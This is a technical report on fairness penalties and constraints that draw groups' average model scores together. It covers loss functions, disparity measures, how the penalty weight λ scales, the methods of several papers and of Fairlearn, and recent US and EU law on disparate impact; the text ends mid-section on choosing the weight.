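# Penalties that pull groups' average predictions together, and what they cost in accuracy

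## Scores, groups and prediction error

Lenders and employers use statistical models to score people on, for example, how likely they are to repay a loan or how well they will do in a job. The average score often differs between groups, such as men and women or Black and white applicants. A disparity penalty is meant to shrink such differences. The developer adds a term to the error that training minimises, and this term grows as the groups' average scores move apart. Training then favours a model with similar averages, even where another model would predict somewhat better. A stricter variant sets a limit on the gap and rules out every model that exceeds it. Both methods belong to algorithmic fairness, the part of machine learning that studies how automated decisions affect different groups, and both usually reduce accuracy to some extent.

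### How a model learns to score people

A predictive model uses facts about a person, called features, to compute a number, called the person's score. In regression, the score estimates a quantity, such as an exam mark or next year's medical costs. In classification, the outcome is a yes or a no (the borrower repays or defaults), and the score is the predicted probability of a yes. People who score above a chosen threshold, say 50%, receive a positive decision. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive a positive decision.

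Developers fit the model to past cases whose outcomes they know. They choose a loss, which is a rule for measuring how bad a single prediction was. A computer then adjusts the model's internal settings to make the average loss over those cases as low as possible. Every person counts equally in that average, whatever their group.

The usual loss in regression is squared error, the square of the residual, which is the difference between the actual outcome and the prediction. Suppose two people have identical inputs, so the model must give them the same score, and their outcomes are 40 and 60. A score of 50 misses each by 10, for an average squared error of 100. A score of 55 misses one by 15 and the other by 5, which raises the average to 125. For people with identical inputs, the score that minimizes average squared error is always their mean outcome.

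Classification mostly uses log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. A score of 80% gives a log loss of 0.22 if the borrower repays and 1.61 if the borrower defaults. If 70 out of 100 borrowers whose inputs to the model are identical repay, giving them all a score of 70% produces an average log loss of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for a score of 50% and 0.76 for a score of 90%. The best score is again the one that matches the average outcome.

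In the narrow sense, accuracy is the share of decisions that turn out right. With a threshold of 50%, the lender approves all 100 borrowers and is right 70 times whether the score is 70% or 90%, so accuracy is the same for the good score and the overconfident one. Developers therefore tend to train on log loss and report accuracy afterwards. People also use "accuracy" loosely for any kind of predictive quality, so the loss of accuracy from a penalty may mean a rise in squared error.

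An ordinary model reproduces the group differences in its data. If one group's outcomes average 40 and another's average 65, and the features let the model distinguish the groups reasonably well, the scores with the lowest loss will also average about 40 and 65. This happens whether the groups really differ in the thing being predicted or the difference comes from a flaw in how it was recorded.

### Three groups and a penalty

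The running example in this report is a model that gives people scores from 0 to 100. The mean score is 40 for a disadvantaged group (20% of the population), 50 for a general group (60%) and 65 for an advantaged group (20%). Weighting each mean by the group's share of the population gives an overall mean of 51. The scores could be predicted exam marks, or predicted probabilities expressed as percentages.

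The difference between two groups' means is the mean gap, and the widest one here is 25 points. A disparity penalty draws the three means towards each other. In the simplest case the overall mean stays where it was, and the groups move like this:

| Group | Share of people | Mean with no penalty | Mean with every gap halved | Mean with every gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged | 20% | 40 | 45.5 | 51 |
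| General | 60% | 50 | 50.5 | 51 |
| Advantaged | 20% | 65 | 58 | 51 |

The last column shows mean parity, where every group has the same average score. Reaching parity raises the disadvantaged group's average by 11 points and lowers the advantaged group's by 14, while the general group's barely changes. A light penalty moves the averages only part of the way.

How individual scores change depends on whether the model may use group membership when it makes a prediction. A group-aware model may, so it can add 11 points to the score of every member of the disadvantaged group without changing their order within the group. A group-blind model has to rely less on features that differ between the groups, such as postcode or school, which also changes the order of people within each group. Ferrara (2026) points out in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that deleting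 the protected attribute from the data does not produce equal treatment, because other variables stand in for it.

Mean parity is one of several conditions that people have in mind when they ask for a fair model:

- **Statistical parity**, or demographic parity, holds when the whole distribution of scores, or the rate of positive decisions, is the same in every group.
- **Equal error rates** hold when the model wrongly rejects the same share of true positives, and wrongly accepts the same share of true negatives, in every group.
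- **Calibration** holds when a score means the same thing in every group, so that 70% of the people who score 70% turn out positive whichever group they belong to.

Checking for equal error rates or calibration requires knowing what happened to people, while checking for mean parity or statistical parity requires only the scores or decisions. A developer can therefore impose either kind of parity without trusting the recorded outcomes, but achieving it doesn't show that the scores are right.

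### Where the comparison of groups comes from

The practice of comparing groups' results predates machine learning, and much of it comes from American employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their group. Disparate impact means using a rule that is neutral on its face but disadvantages one group more than others without adequate justification. A claimant has to show intent for disparate treatment but not for disparate impact. The Supreme Court established disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991.

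A disparity alone does not decide a disparate-impact case, because the employer can defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. The claimant can still win by pointing to an alternative practice that would serve the employer's purpose with less disparity. Penalties matter most to a lawyer at this last step, since a penalised model with a smaller gap and almost the same error is a natural candidate for the alternative.

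A panel of 32 professionals in California framed an 80% test for deciding when a disparity is large enough to count. The state published it in 1972, and federal agencies adopted it in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The agencies compare each race, sex or ethnic group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate, and generally take a rate below four-fifths of the highest as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Courts have questioned the cut-off as arbitrary since the 1980s, but it is now also used in software. Ferrara describes an audit practice in which people compute one disparity figure and compare it with a fixed threshold such as four-fifths.

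The four-fifths rule concerns selection rates, and a penalty on averages can leave those far apart. Suppose that scores in each of the three groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, and that an employer accepts everyone above 60. Without a penalty, the employer accepts about 9% of the disadvantaged group, 25% of the general group and 63% of the advantaged group, so the disadvantaged group's rate is about a seventh of the advantaged group's. Halving the gaps between the group means, with the spreads unchanged, raises the disadvantaged group's rate to 17% and lowers the advantaged group's to 45%. The ratio is then 0.37, still less than half the rule's minimum of 0.8.

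An employer might want to close the remaining gap by adjusting scores group by group. The US Employment Service did something similar in the 1980s, when it reported job-seekers' aptitude test results as percentiles within their own racial group. Congress banned this in the same 1991 Act that codified disparate impact. Under the Act, employers may not adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A group-aware hiring model that adds 11 points to every disadvantaged applicant's score therefore looks very much like what Congress prohibited.

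The law is less clear about a group-blind model that was subject to a penalty only during training. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city of New Haven committed disparate treatment when it threw out a firefighters' promotion exam because of the racial pattern in the results. The majority also wrote that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Training with a penalty resembles designing a test more than discarding its results, since no applicant has yet received a score. But the developer uses group data to change group results, so the analogy is quite uncertain.

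### The law in late 2026

On April 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025). He made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and told all agencies to deprioritise its enforcement. He also ordered a review of pending cases, including those under the fair-lending and fair-housing laws, and asked the Attorney General to examine whether federal authority overrides similar state rules. His stated reason is that the doctrine all but forces businesses into racial balancing because they fear liability for any difference in outcomes.

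The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had taken a different approach two years earlier. Its *Title VII and AI* (2023) explained how existing law might apply to the adverse impact of AI selection tools. The law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that after the order, the commission's chair promised to comply "fully and robustly", and the EEOC removed that guidance from its website.

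On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. In the department's view, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, useful or serves a valid business purpose. A claimant has to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and name an alternative that is equally effective and less unequal. A strict reading of "equally effective" would make the size of the loss in accuracy decisive, because a penalised model that predicts slightly worse than the employer's own might not qualify. According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026), the department's lawyers also concluded that the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, are unlawful.

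Other agencies moved in the same direction:

- The Transportation Department announced in June that it was rescinding part of its civil rights regulations, as Claims Journal reported in *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).
- The government's personnel office, OPM, removed the Uniform Guidelines from its own hiring regulations through an interim rule, while keeping the requirement that employment practices be job-related.
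- The Federal Trade Commission swore off disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, a step that Appel (2026), in *FTC pares back disparate impact*, places in August.

The EEOC plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and that other agencies could keep applying the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal is going to the White House for review.

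None of this repeals the statute. The law firm Epstein Becker Green, in *The Death of Disparate Impact*, stresses that the June opinion is neither a court ruling nor legislation and binds only the EEOC. Private claims and claims under state law survive it, as the National Law Review notes in *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). An American employer with a lopsided screening model therefore has much less to fear from federal agencies than in 2023, but a rejected applicant can still sue. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the doctrine in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* because it rightly focuses on whether a screening device measures what the job requires, in her view. She and Trump disagree about whether disparate impact mostly leads employers to check that their tests are valid, as her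 account suggests, or to even out the numbers between groups, as his does. A disparity penalty is fairly plainly a way of evening out the numbers, though an employer might use one to find a test that is just as valid and less lopsided.

On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a challenge to admissions at four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland, as Balingit (2026) reports in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*. Students there enter a lottery if they score well enough on standardised tests, and those from more affluent schools need higher scores. A parents' group contends that the district designed this race-neutral policy to admit more Black and Latino students at the expense of Asian American ones. Lower courts dismissed the suit because Asian American students still won a larger share of places than their share of applicants.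 The justices will consider whether a group that claims to be the target of a neutral policy must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination. The case concerns schools, but it could also affect employment, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*. The admissions policy also resembles penalised training, where a developer picks a rule partly for its effect on groups, although the rule never mentions group membership.

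European Union law has changed much less. Its counterpart to disparate impact is indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral rule puts people of one sex or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The directives that define it do not set a four-fifths rule. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice considered a British employment rule that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women could satisfy, a ratio of 0.89, and thought the difference too small on its face to show indirect discrimination. EU law also restricts group-aware scoring in some cases. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the same court struck down the exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums on actuarial grounds.

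The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, classes most systems for hiring and for scoring people's credit as high-risk. Providers of these systems must examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and may, under strict conditions, process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them. The Act sets no numerical limit on the gap between groups' scores.

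## How the penalty is written

Training with a disparity penalty means minimising a sum:

average loss + λ × disparity

The loss is squared error or log loss, and the penalty weight λ sets how much the disparity counts. Setting λ to 0 gives the ordinary model.

*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) sorts existing penalties into three families. Some match a statistic of the predictions across groups, some align a neural network's internal representations of different groups, and some reduce any statistical dependence between prediction and group. A penalty on averages matches about the simplest statistic there is, but developers can write it in many ways, so the models in two papers may be quite different even if both were trained with a penalty on "the gap".

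### Measures of disparity

Write mₖ for the mean score of group k, pₖ for the group's share of the population, and m for the overall mean. With two groups, the obvious measures are the absolute mean gap, ∣m₁ − m₂∣, and its square. With three or more, the developer has to combine several gaps into one number. In the running example the means are 40, 50 and 65, the shares are 20%, 60% and 20%, and the overall mean is 51:

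| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute mean gap, summed over pairs of groups | Σ ∣mⱼ − mₖ∣ | 10 + 15 + 25 = 50 |
| Squared mean gap, summed over pairs of groups | Σ (mⱼ − mₖ)² | 100 + 225 + 625 = 950 |
| Sum of absolute deviations from the overall mean | Σ ∣mₖ − m∣ | 11 + 1 + 14 = 26 |
| Share-weighted between-group variance | Σ pₖ(mₖ − m)² | 24.2 + 0.6 + 39.2 = 64 |
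| Unweighted variance of the K group means, around their plain average m′ = 51.7 | (1/K) Σ (mₖ − m′)² | 316.7 / 3 = 105.6 |
| Largest gap | highest mₖ − lowest mₖ | 65 − 40 = 25 |
| Covariance between score and membership of group k | pₖ(mₖ − m) | −2.2, −0.6 and 2.8 |

All of these penalties are zero at mean parity, but away from parity they weight the groups differently. The largest gap depends only on the two extreme groups, so the general group doesn't affect it. With absolute deviations, moving a group one point closer to the overall mean lowers the penalty by the same amount whether the group started 1 point away or 14. Squared deviations give more weight to distant groups, since going from 14 points to 13 lowers the squared deviation by 27, while going from 1 to 0 lowers it by only 1.

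With more than two groups, whether zero covariance guarantees mean parity depends on how the groups are coded. The table gives each group its own indicator, which is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, and the three covariances are all zero only at mean parity. Coding the groups as 0, 1 and 2 instead gives a single covariance, which here is 0.2 × (65 − 40) = 5. That covariance would be zero if the disadvantaged and advantaged groups both averaged 45, even if the general group averaged 55. Wei, Li and colleagues (2023) prove more generally in *Mean Parity Fair Regression in RKHS* that mean parity always implies zero covariance, but that the reverse holds only if the coding keeps the groups sufficiently distinct, as separate indicators do.

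### Why λ does not carry over between papers

Suppose there are only two groups, with shares p and 1 − p and a gap of Δ between their means. The overall mean lies (1 − p)Δ from the mean of the group with share p, and pΔ from the other group's mean. The share-weighted variance is therefore

p × (1 − p)²Δ² + (1 − p) × p²Δ² = p(1 − p)Δ²

The variance of two groups' average predictions, weighted by group size, is a quarter of the squared gap between them when the groups are equally large, and 9% of it when the split is 10:90. A λ of 1 on the squared gap is therefore equivalent to a λ of 4 on the variance for equal groups, and to a λ of about 11 for a 10:90 split.

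The effect on scores is easiest to see in a group-aware model that minimises squared error, where shifting all of a group's scores by t points adds t² to that group's average squared error. A variance penalty moves a group that starts d points from the overall mean to the distance a that minimises (d − a)² + λa², which is a = d / (1 + λ). Setting λ to 1 therefore halves every gap, whatever the groups' relative sizes. If the penalty is instead on the squared gap between two groups, the same λ removes 80% of the gap when the groups are equally large and 92% when the split is 10:90.

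Both kinds of variance are weighted sums of the squared gaps between pairs of groups. The share-weighted variance weights each pair by pⱼpₖ, and the unweighted variance weights every pair by 1/K². In the example, the squared gaps sum to 950, so the unweighted variance is 950 / 9 = 105.6. *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (2023) uses the unweighted identity in a proof about groups' losses. The gap between the disadvantaged and advantaged groups contributes 25 of the 64 points of share-weighted variance, but 69 of the 106 points of unweighted variance. Dropping the shares therefore makes the penalty focus more on these two small groups. With λ at 1, the unweighted penalty reduces their gap from 25 points to 9.4, compared with 12.5 for the share-weighted one.

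A value of λ means little without the full formula it belongs to, because its effect also depends on the units of the scores and on whether the loss is summed or averaged. If a developer rescales scores from 0–100 to 0–1, squared error and squared gaps both shrink by a factor of 10,000, so a penalty on the squared gap can keep the same λ. An absolute gap shrinks by a factor of only 100, so λ must be divided by 100 to have the same effect. A developer who sums the loss over all people instead of averaging it must multiply λ by the number of people.

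### Penalties and constraints

With a constraint, the developer minimises the average loss alone, but only among models whose disparity is at most ε, the tolerance.

Every penalised model also solves a constrained problem. Suppose training with some λ produces a model with a disparity of 16. If another model had a disparity of 16 or less and a lower loss, its penalised sum would be lower too, and training would have produced that model instead. So the penalised model has the lowest loss of all models whose disparity is within a tolerance of 16.

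The reverse conversion, from a tolerance to a λ that gives the same model, works when the loss and the disparity are both convex, meaning roughly that they are bowl-shaped in the model's internal settings. Linear regression with a penalty on the absolute or squared gap meets this condition, but neural networks generally don't. With a neural network, the best model at some tolerance may not correspond to any λ, and the gap may drop abruptly as a developer slowly raises λ.

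Where the correspondence holds, λ is roughly the amount by which the loss would fall if the developer raised the limit by one unit. In the example, a penalty on the share-weighted variance with λ = 1 reduces that variance from 64 to 16, and raising the limit from 16 to 17 would lower the average squared error by about 1.

Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, stress that the two approaches still differ in meaning, because a constraint sets the most unfairness the user will accept, while a penalty sets the rate at which the user trades accuracy for fairness. This difference matters in practice when the data change. Suppose the developer retrains the model on a new population in which the widest gap is 50 points instead of 25. With λ still at 1, the gap in the new model is 25. A tolerance of 12.5 would keep it at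 12.5, but with a greater loss of accuracy. An organisation that has promised a regulator a maximum gap needs the tolerance, while one that only wants to avoid disparities it can fix with little loss of accuracy is probably better off with λ.

Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026) point out in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* that a penalty alone also doesn't guarantee any particular gap. They add a final layer to a neural network that takes a batch of raw predictions and replaces it with the closest batch whose gap is within ±ε. When the limit is on the plain mean gap and closeness is measured by squared distance, the layer shifts everyone in a group by the same amount, and shifts the smaller group further. But the layer needs people's group labels at prediction time, so the model is group-aware, and a person's score depends on who else is in the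 batch. Limiting the gap in every batch would be too restrictive when batches are very small, so Troxell and colleagues let single batches exceed the limit and adjust later predictions until the running average meets it.

*FairProp* (2026) uses a similar projection inside graph neural networks, which make predictions about items linked to one another. The projection either removes the gap between the groups' average internal representations or caps it at a tolerance.

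An exact constraint holds exactly only on the data the developer used to impose it. In the simulations of *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026), a tolerance of zero could still leave a gap on new data, because the method had learned its adjustment from a different sample.

### Overshooting parity

Some penalties use the plain difference between two means, with its sign and without squaring it: λ × (m₂ − m₁), where group 2 starts out ahead. The sum then keeps falling as group 1 gains on group 2, even after group 1 has overtaken it. Take a group-aware model, squared error and two equally large groups that average 40 and 65. Narrowing the gap from 25 to Δ adds (25 − Δ)² / 4 to the average squared error, and minimising this together with each penalty gives the following gaps:

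| Penalty | Remaining gap | λ = 5 | λ = 12.5 | λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed gap, λΔ | 25 − 2λ | 15 | 0 | −15 |
| Absolute gap, λ∣Δ∣ | 25 − 2λ, but never below 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared gap, λΔ² | 25 / (1 + 4λ) | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

At a λ of 20, the signed penalty turns a 25-point disadvantage into a 15-point lead. The squared penalty cannot reverse the gap because its slope shrinks to zero as the gap closes. For the same reason, it never quite reaches parity. Near zero, closing the rest of the gap barely reduces the penalty but still adds error. The absolute penalty has a kink at zero, so it reaches exact parity at a finite λ and stays there as λ increases.

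Nakamoto and colleagues use a signed penalty, but apply it to the difference in true positive rates between a reference group and each other group. They note that when the penalty's weight is extremely large, the loss is lowest if the model gives everyone in the reference group a probability of 0 and everyone in the other groups a probability of 1. Because the signed penalty is linear in the predictions, they could turn the whole problem into ordinary classification with a weight for each person.

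*Fairness Warnings and Fair-MAML* (2019) leaves the comparison group out of its penalty, which is 1 minus the average rate at which the protected group receives positive predictions. The penalty reaches zero only when every member of that group gets a positive prediction. A small λ may still bring the groups near parity, but the penalty keeps falling if the protected group's rate rises past that point, so a developer has to check the resulting gap.

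### Linear regression with equal means

Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013), in *Controlling Attribute Effect in Linear Regression*, were the first to study linear regression under constraints of this kind. They minimised squared error while requiring the groups to have equal mean predictions or equal mean residuals, and derived the solutions analytically. They also allowed for gaps explained by legitimate factors, such as years of education. A propensity model uses these factors to estimate how likely a person is to belong to one of the groups. The developer can use it to separate the part of the gap that the factors explain, and constrain only the rest.

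Du, Wu and Tong (2021), in *Fair Regression under Sample Selection Bias*, give an explicit formula for the case of two groups with equal means. Let X be the table of everyone's features, b the coefficients of the ordinary regression, and d the list of differences between the two groups' average features. The ordinary model's mean gap is then dᵀb, each feature's difference times its coefficient, added up. After some rearranging, the coefficients with equal means are

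b − [dᵀb / dᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹d] × (XᵀX)⁻¹d

Du and colleagues add a signed penalty to the squared error and solve for the one λ at which the gap between the groups' average predictions is exactly zero, so the penalty cannot overshoot. The resulting formula subtracts just enough of one particular combination of features to cancel the gap.

Suppose a model predicts university marks from school exam results and attendance, both measured in standard deviations and uncorrelated overall. The ordinary coefficients are 6 and 4. One group is ahead by 1 standard deviation on exams and 0.5 on attendance, so its predicted marks are 6 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 8 points higher on average. The formula changes the coefficients to −0.4 and 0.8, and the gap becomes −0.4 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0. The model now predicts slightly lower marks for people with better exam results, which is hard to defend to an applicant. The example is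 extreme because both features differ between the groups and the model has no other features. A third, uncorrelated feature with the same average in both groups would keep its full coefficient.

Wei and colleagues extend the closed form to several groups and to flexible, curved regression functions. They also consider two ways to permit some disparity. One is to cap the sum of absolute deviations, but they object that such a cap ignores how the disparity falls on each group: a total of 13 could mean that every group's deviation has halved, or that one group's has hardly changed. They prefer to multiply every group's original deviation by the same fraction α. The best model under this condition turns out to be a simple mixture,

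(1 − α) × equal-means model + α × ordinary model

so a developer can train two models and average their predictions to get every level of disparity in between. In the running example, an α of 0.5 gives the same halved gaps as a variance penalty with λ at 1.

### Limits on covariance and explained variance

In classification, developers would often like to limit the gap in selection rates. These are awkward to train on, because a person's decision flips abruptly as the score crosses the threshold. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, took the American 80% rule as their inspiration but put the limit on a smoother quantity:

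−c ≤ average of (zᵢ − z̄) × sᵢ ≤ c

Here zᵢ marks whether person i belongs to the group, z̄ is the group's share of the population, and sᵢ is the person's signed distance from the decision boundary, which is positive for people the model accepts. The middle term is the covariance between group membership and distance, which equals z̄(1 − z̄) times the gap between the average distances inside and outside the group. The same limit c therefore allows a larger gap for small groups. For example, a limit of 0.05 allows a gap of 0.2 when the group is half the population and 0.56 when it is a tenth.

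They applied the limit to logistic regression and two other linear classifiers. For race, they used five limits, one per group. They needed the sensitive attribute only during training, so the finished model makes predictions without it. Most people in their data belonged to the negative class, and the limits always led the classifier to assign more people to that class. To counter this, they counted errors on the positive class twice.

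In logistic regression, the distance is the log-odds of the score, ln(s / (1 − s)), so a covariance of zero equalises the groups' average log-odds but not necessarily their average probabilities. Suppose everyone in one group scores 90.9%, while half of the other group scores 50% and half scores 99%. Both groups have average log-odds of 2.3, but their average scores are 90.9% and 74.5%. Scores near 0% or 100% have a large effect on average log-odds, and a developer who wants mean parity of the scores should check the average scores separately.

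In *Nonconvex Optimization for Regression with Fairness Constraints*, Komiyama, Takeda and colleagues limit the share of the predictions' variance that the sensitive attributes explain. For group membership, this share is the between-group variance divided by the total variance of the scores. If the between-group variance is 64 and scores in each of the three groups have a standard deviation of 15, the total variance is 64 + 225 = 289 and group membership explains 22% of it. Lowering that to 5%, with the spread inside the groups unchanged, would shrink the widest gap between group averages from 25 points to about 11. The measure has no units and covers several attributes at once, including continuous ones like age.

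Scutari, Panero and Proissl (2021), in *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty*, use a penalty to enforce the same kind of limit. They first remove from the ordinary features everything that the sensitive attributes predict linearly. Then they penalise only the squared coefficients of the sensitive attributes, and choose the penalty weight at which the share explained by those attributes meets the user's limit. They equate a share of zero with statistical parity, but when the sensitive attributes are group categories, it guarantees only that the groups' average predictions are equal. Their model also uses the sensitive attributes as predictors, which many employers and lenders could not do.

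### Penalties on pairs of people

Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, compare people one pair at a time, always taking one person from each of two groups. They weight each pair by w, which is larger the more similar the two people's actual outcomes are, and propose three penalties:

- **Individual:** the average over pairs of w × (sᵢ − sⱼ)²
- **Group:** the square of the average over pairs of w × (sᵢ − sⱼ)
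- **Hybrid:** the group penalty computed separately for positive and negative outcomes, then added up

Positive and negative differences can cancel in the group penalty because it averages them before squaring, while the individual penalty squares each difference first. Suppose two pairs have equal weight, and the member of group 1 scores 10 points higher in one pair and 10 points lower in the other. The group penalty is zero, and the individual penalty is 100 times the weight.

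If w is 1 for every pair, the group penalty is the squared mean gap, and the individual penalty is the squared mean gap plus the variance of scores inside each group. The disadvantaged and advantaged groups have a mean gap of 25 and standard deviations of 15, so their individual penalty is 625 + 225 + 225 = 1,075, and 450 of it would remain after the averages had become equal. A large λ on such a penalty pushes all scores towards a single value. Berk and colleagues note that a constant prediction minimises all three penalties, and they report that their models approach one as λ grows. A penalty on the mean gap alone does not force predictions to be constant, since it is already zero for any model with equal group averages.

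Experiments on six datasets measured how much these penalties reduce accuracy. In regression, the weight w on a pair fell quickly as the pair's outcomes diverged, and in classification, only pairs with the same outcome counted. With these weights, the group penalty no longer compares the groups' overall averages. A perfect model would have a small penalty even if one group's outcomes, and hence its scores, were much higher.

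### Parity of the whole distribution

Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, require much more than equal averages. At every possible threshold z, the share of each group that scores at least z has to be within a tolerance εₖ of the share in the whole population:

∣P(score ≥ z in group k) − P(score ≥ z overall)∣ ≤ εₖ

In the earlier example of an employer who accepts everyone above 60, about 30% of all people reach the threshold. A tolerance of 5 percentage points would accept the general group's 25%, but not the disadvantaged group's 9% or the advantaged group's 63%. It would also have to hold at a threshold of 59, of 61, and at every other one, which makes infinitely many conditions. Agarwal and colleagues deal with these as follows:

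1. They round scores down to a grid of, say, 100 values, so that only 100 thresholds matter.
2. They turn the prediction into a series of yes-or-no questions. For each person and each threshold, the question is whether the score should reach it, and the cost of a yes is the change in loss from raising the score past that point.
3. Each condition gets its own penalty weight, which makes a yes more expensive for groups that are above the overall share at that threshold and cheaper for groups below it.
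4. A standard classification algorithm finds the model with the lowest total cost. The procedure then raises the weights on the conditions that this model violates, up to a fixed total, and trains again.
5. After enough rounds, the result is a random mixture of the models trained along the way, and each prediction comes from one of them.

The developer sets tolerances, and the algorithm finds the weights, two for each group and threshold. The solution provably comes close to the lowest possible loss, and its violations stay close to the tolerances, though the margin on the violations is wider for groups with fewer people in the data. The algorithm also multiplies the size of the original problem by the number of thresholds. Two shortcuts are faster but lack the same guarantee.

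Full parity of distributions can reduce accuracy substantially, and an organisation may only care about a few cut-offs. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) therefore imposes parity only at chosen thresholds or quantiles. A lender with a fixed cut-off at 60 could require the same share of every group to fall below 60, without constraining the rest of the distribution.

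Agarwal and colleagues also study bounded group loss, a constraint that caps the average prediction error in each group but doesn't require the groups' scores to be similar.

### Distance from the overall mean in Fairlearn

Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit, lets developers train models with such limits. For yes-or-no decisions, its parity constraint has a setting called `difference_bound`. According to Fairlearn's *Mitigation* guide, this setting limits how far each group's selection rate can be from the overall rate, not the gap between groups. In the guide's example, the selection rate is 60% for group a, 20% for group b, and 40% overall. Both groups are 20 points from the overall rate, so a bound of 0.2 allows a 40-point gap between them.

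The gap can be twice the bound whenever one group can be at the upper limit while another is at the lower one. This is possible with two groups of equal size, and with the three groups in the running example if the general group stays in the middle. With two groups in a 90:10 split, the overall rate is close to the large group's rate, so most of the gap is the small group's distance from the overall rate, and the gap can be at most 1.11 times the bound. The tolerances of Agarwal and colleagues work the same way, since they also compare each group with the whole population.

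Fairlearn also offers a ratio version, in which each group's rate divided by the overall rate must lie between r and 1/r. To guarantee that every group's rate is at least four-fifths of every other group's, as the four-fifths rule requires, r must be at least the square root of 0.8, or about 0.89. Setting r to 0.8 is not enough, because one group could be at 0.8 times the overall rate and another at 1.25 times, and 0.8 / 1.25 is 0.64.

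The guide lists bounded group loss as the only constraint available for regression. A developer who wants equal mean scores across groups has to write the penalty by hand or use other software.

### Variance of scores and variance of losses

In papers that penalise "variance" between groups, the term may refer to the variance of the groups' losses. *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy* (Khani, Raghunathan and Liang, 2019) defines the loss variance as the variance of individual people's losses, and the coarse loss variance as the variance of the groups' average losses. The coarse loss variance has the same form as the share-weighted variance of mean scores, with losses in place of scores, but a change to the model can lower one while raising the other.

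Suppose that outcomes average 40 in the disadvantaged group, 50 in the general group and 65 in the advantaged group. A model that predicts everyone's outcome perfectly has zero loss, so both loss variances are zero, but the variance of its mean scores is 64. A model that gives everyone a score of 51 has no variance in its scores. It underestimates the advantaged group's outcomes by 14 points on average and overestimates the disadvantaged group's by 11. This adds 196 and 121 to those groups' average squared errors, compared with 1 for the general group. The constant model therefore has a lower penalty than the perfect model if the penalty is on mean scores, but a higher one if it is on losses.

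A loss-based penalty can work without group labels, but a penalty on mean scores needs them to compute each group's mean. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior*, reason that if everyone's loss is about the same, every group's average loss is about the same too, however one draws the groups. They minimise the standard deviation of individual losses while capping the average loss. Without the cap, training could produce a model that is equally bad for everybody. For instance, if outcomes are 0 or 1, predicting 0.5 every time gives each person a squared error of 0.25.

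### Choosing the penalty weight

λ has no natural unit, so developers mostly choose it by trial. Berk and colleagues train a model at each of many values of λ and plot error against disparity. The resulting fairness–accuracy frontier lets a person see how much error each further reduction in disparity adds before choosing a value. If there is already a target for the gap, a simple rule is to take the smallest λ that meets it on people who were not in the training data.

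Another common approach is to set the target as a fraction of the disparity in the ordinary model. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* sets its tolerance to a fraction τ of the original gap. Zafar and colleagues train an unconstrained classifier, measure its covariance, and multiply that by numbers between 1 and 0 to get their limits. The α of Wei and colleagues works much the same way. Fractions don't depend on the scale of the scores, so they are easier to compare across datasets. But they are a poor guide to how much disparity remains, since half of a 25-point gap is 12.5 points, which is more than many ordinary models start with.

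With several groups, a single λ may close one group's gap and barely affect another's. Nakamoto and colleagues give every group its own weight, λₖ, and multiply it by the group's size. That makes trial and error harder, since trying ten values for each of three groups takes 1,000 training runs. They draw sets of weights at random instead, train a model with each set, and keep the one with the best score in five-fold cross-validation, where each fifth of the data in turn serves as the test set. A lower value is better in this version of their score:

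α × remaining unfairness + (1 − α) × lost accuracy

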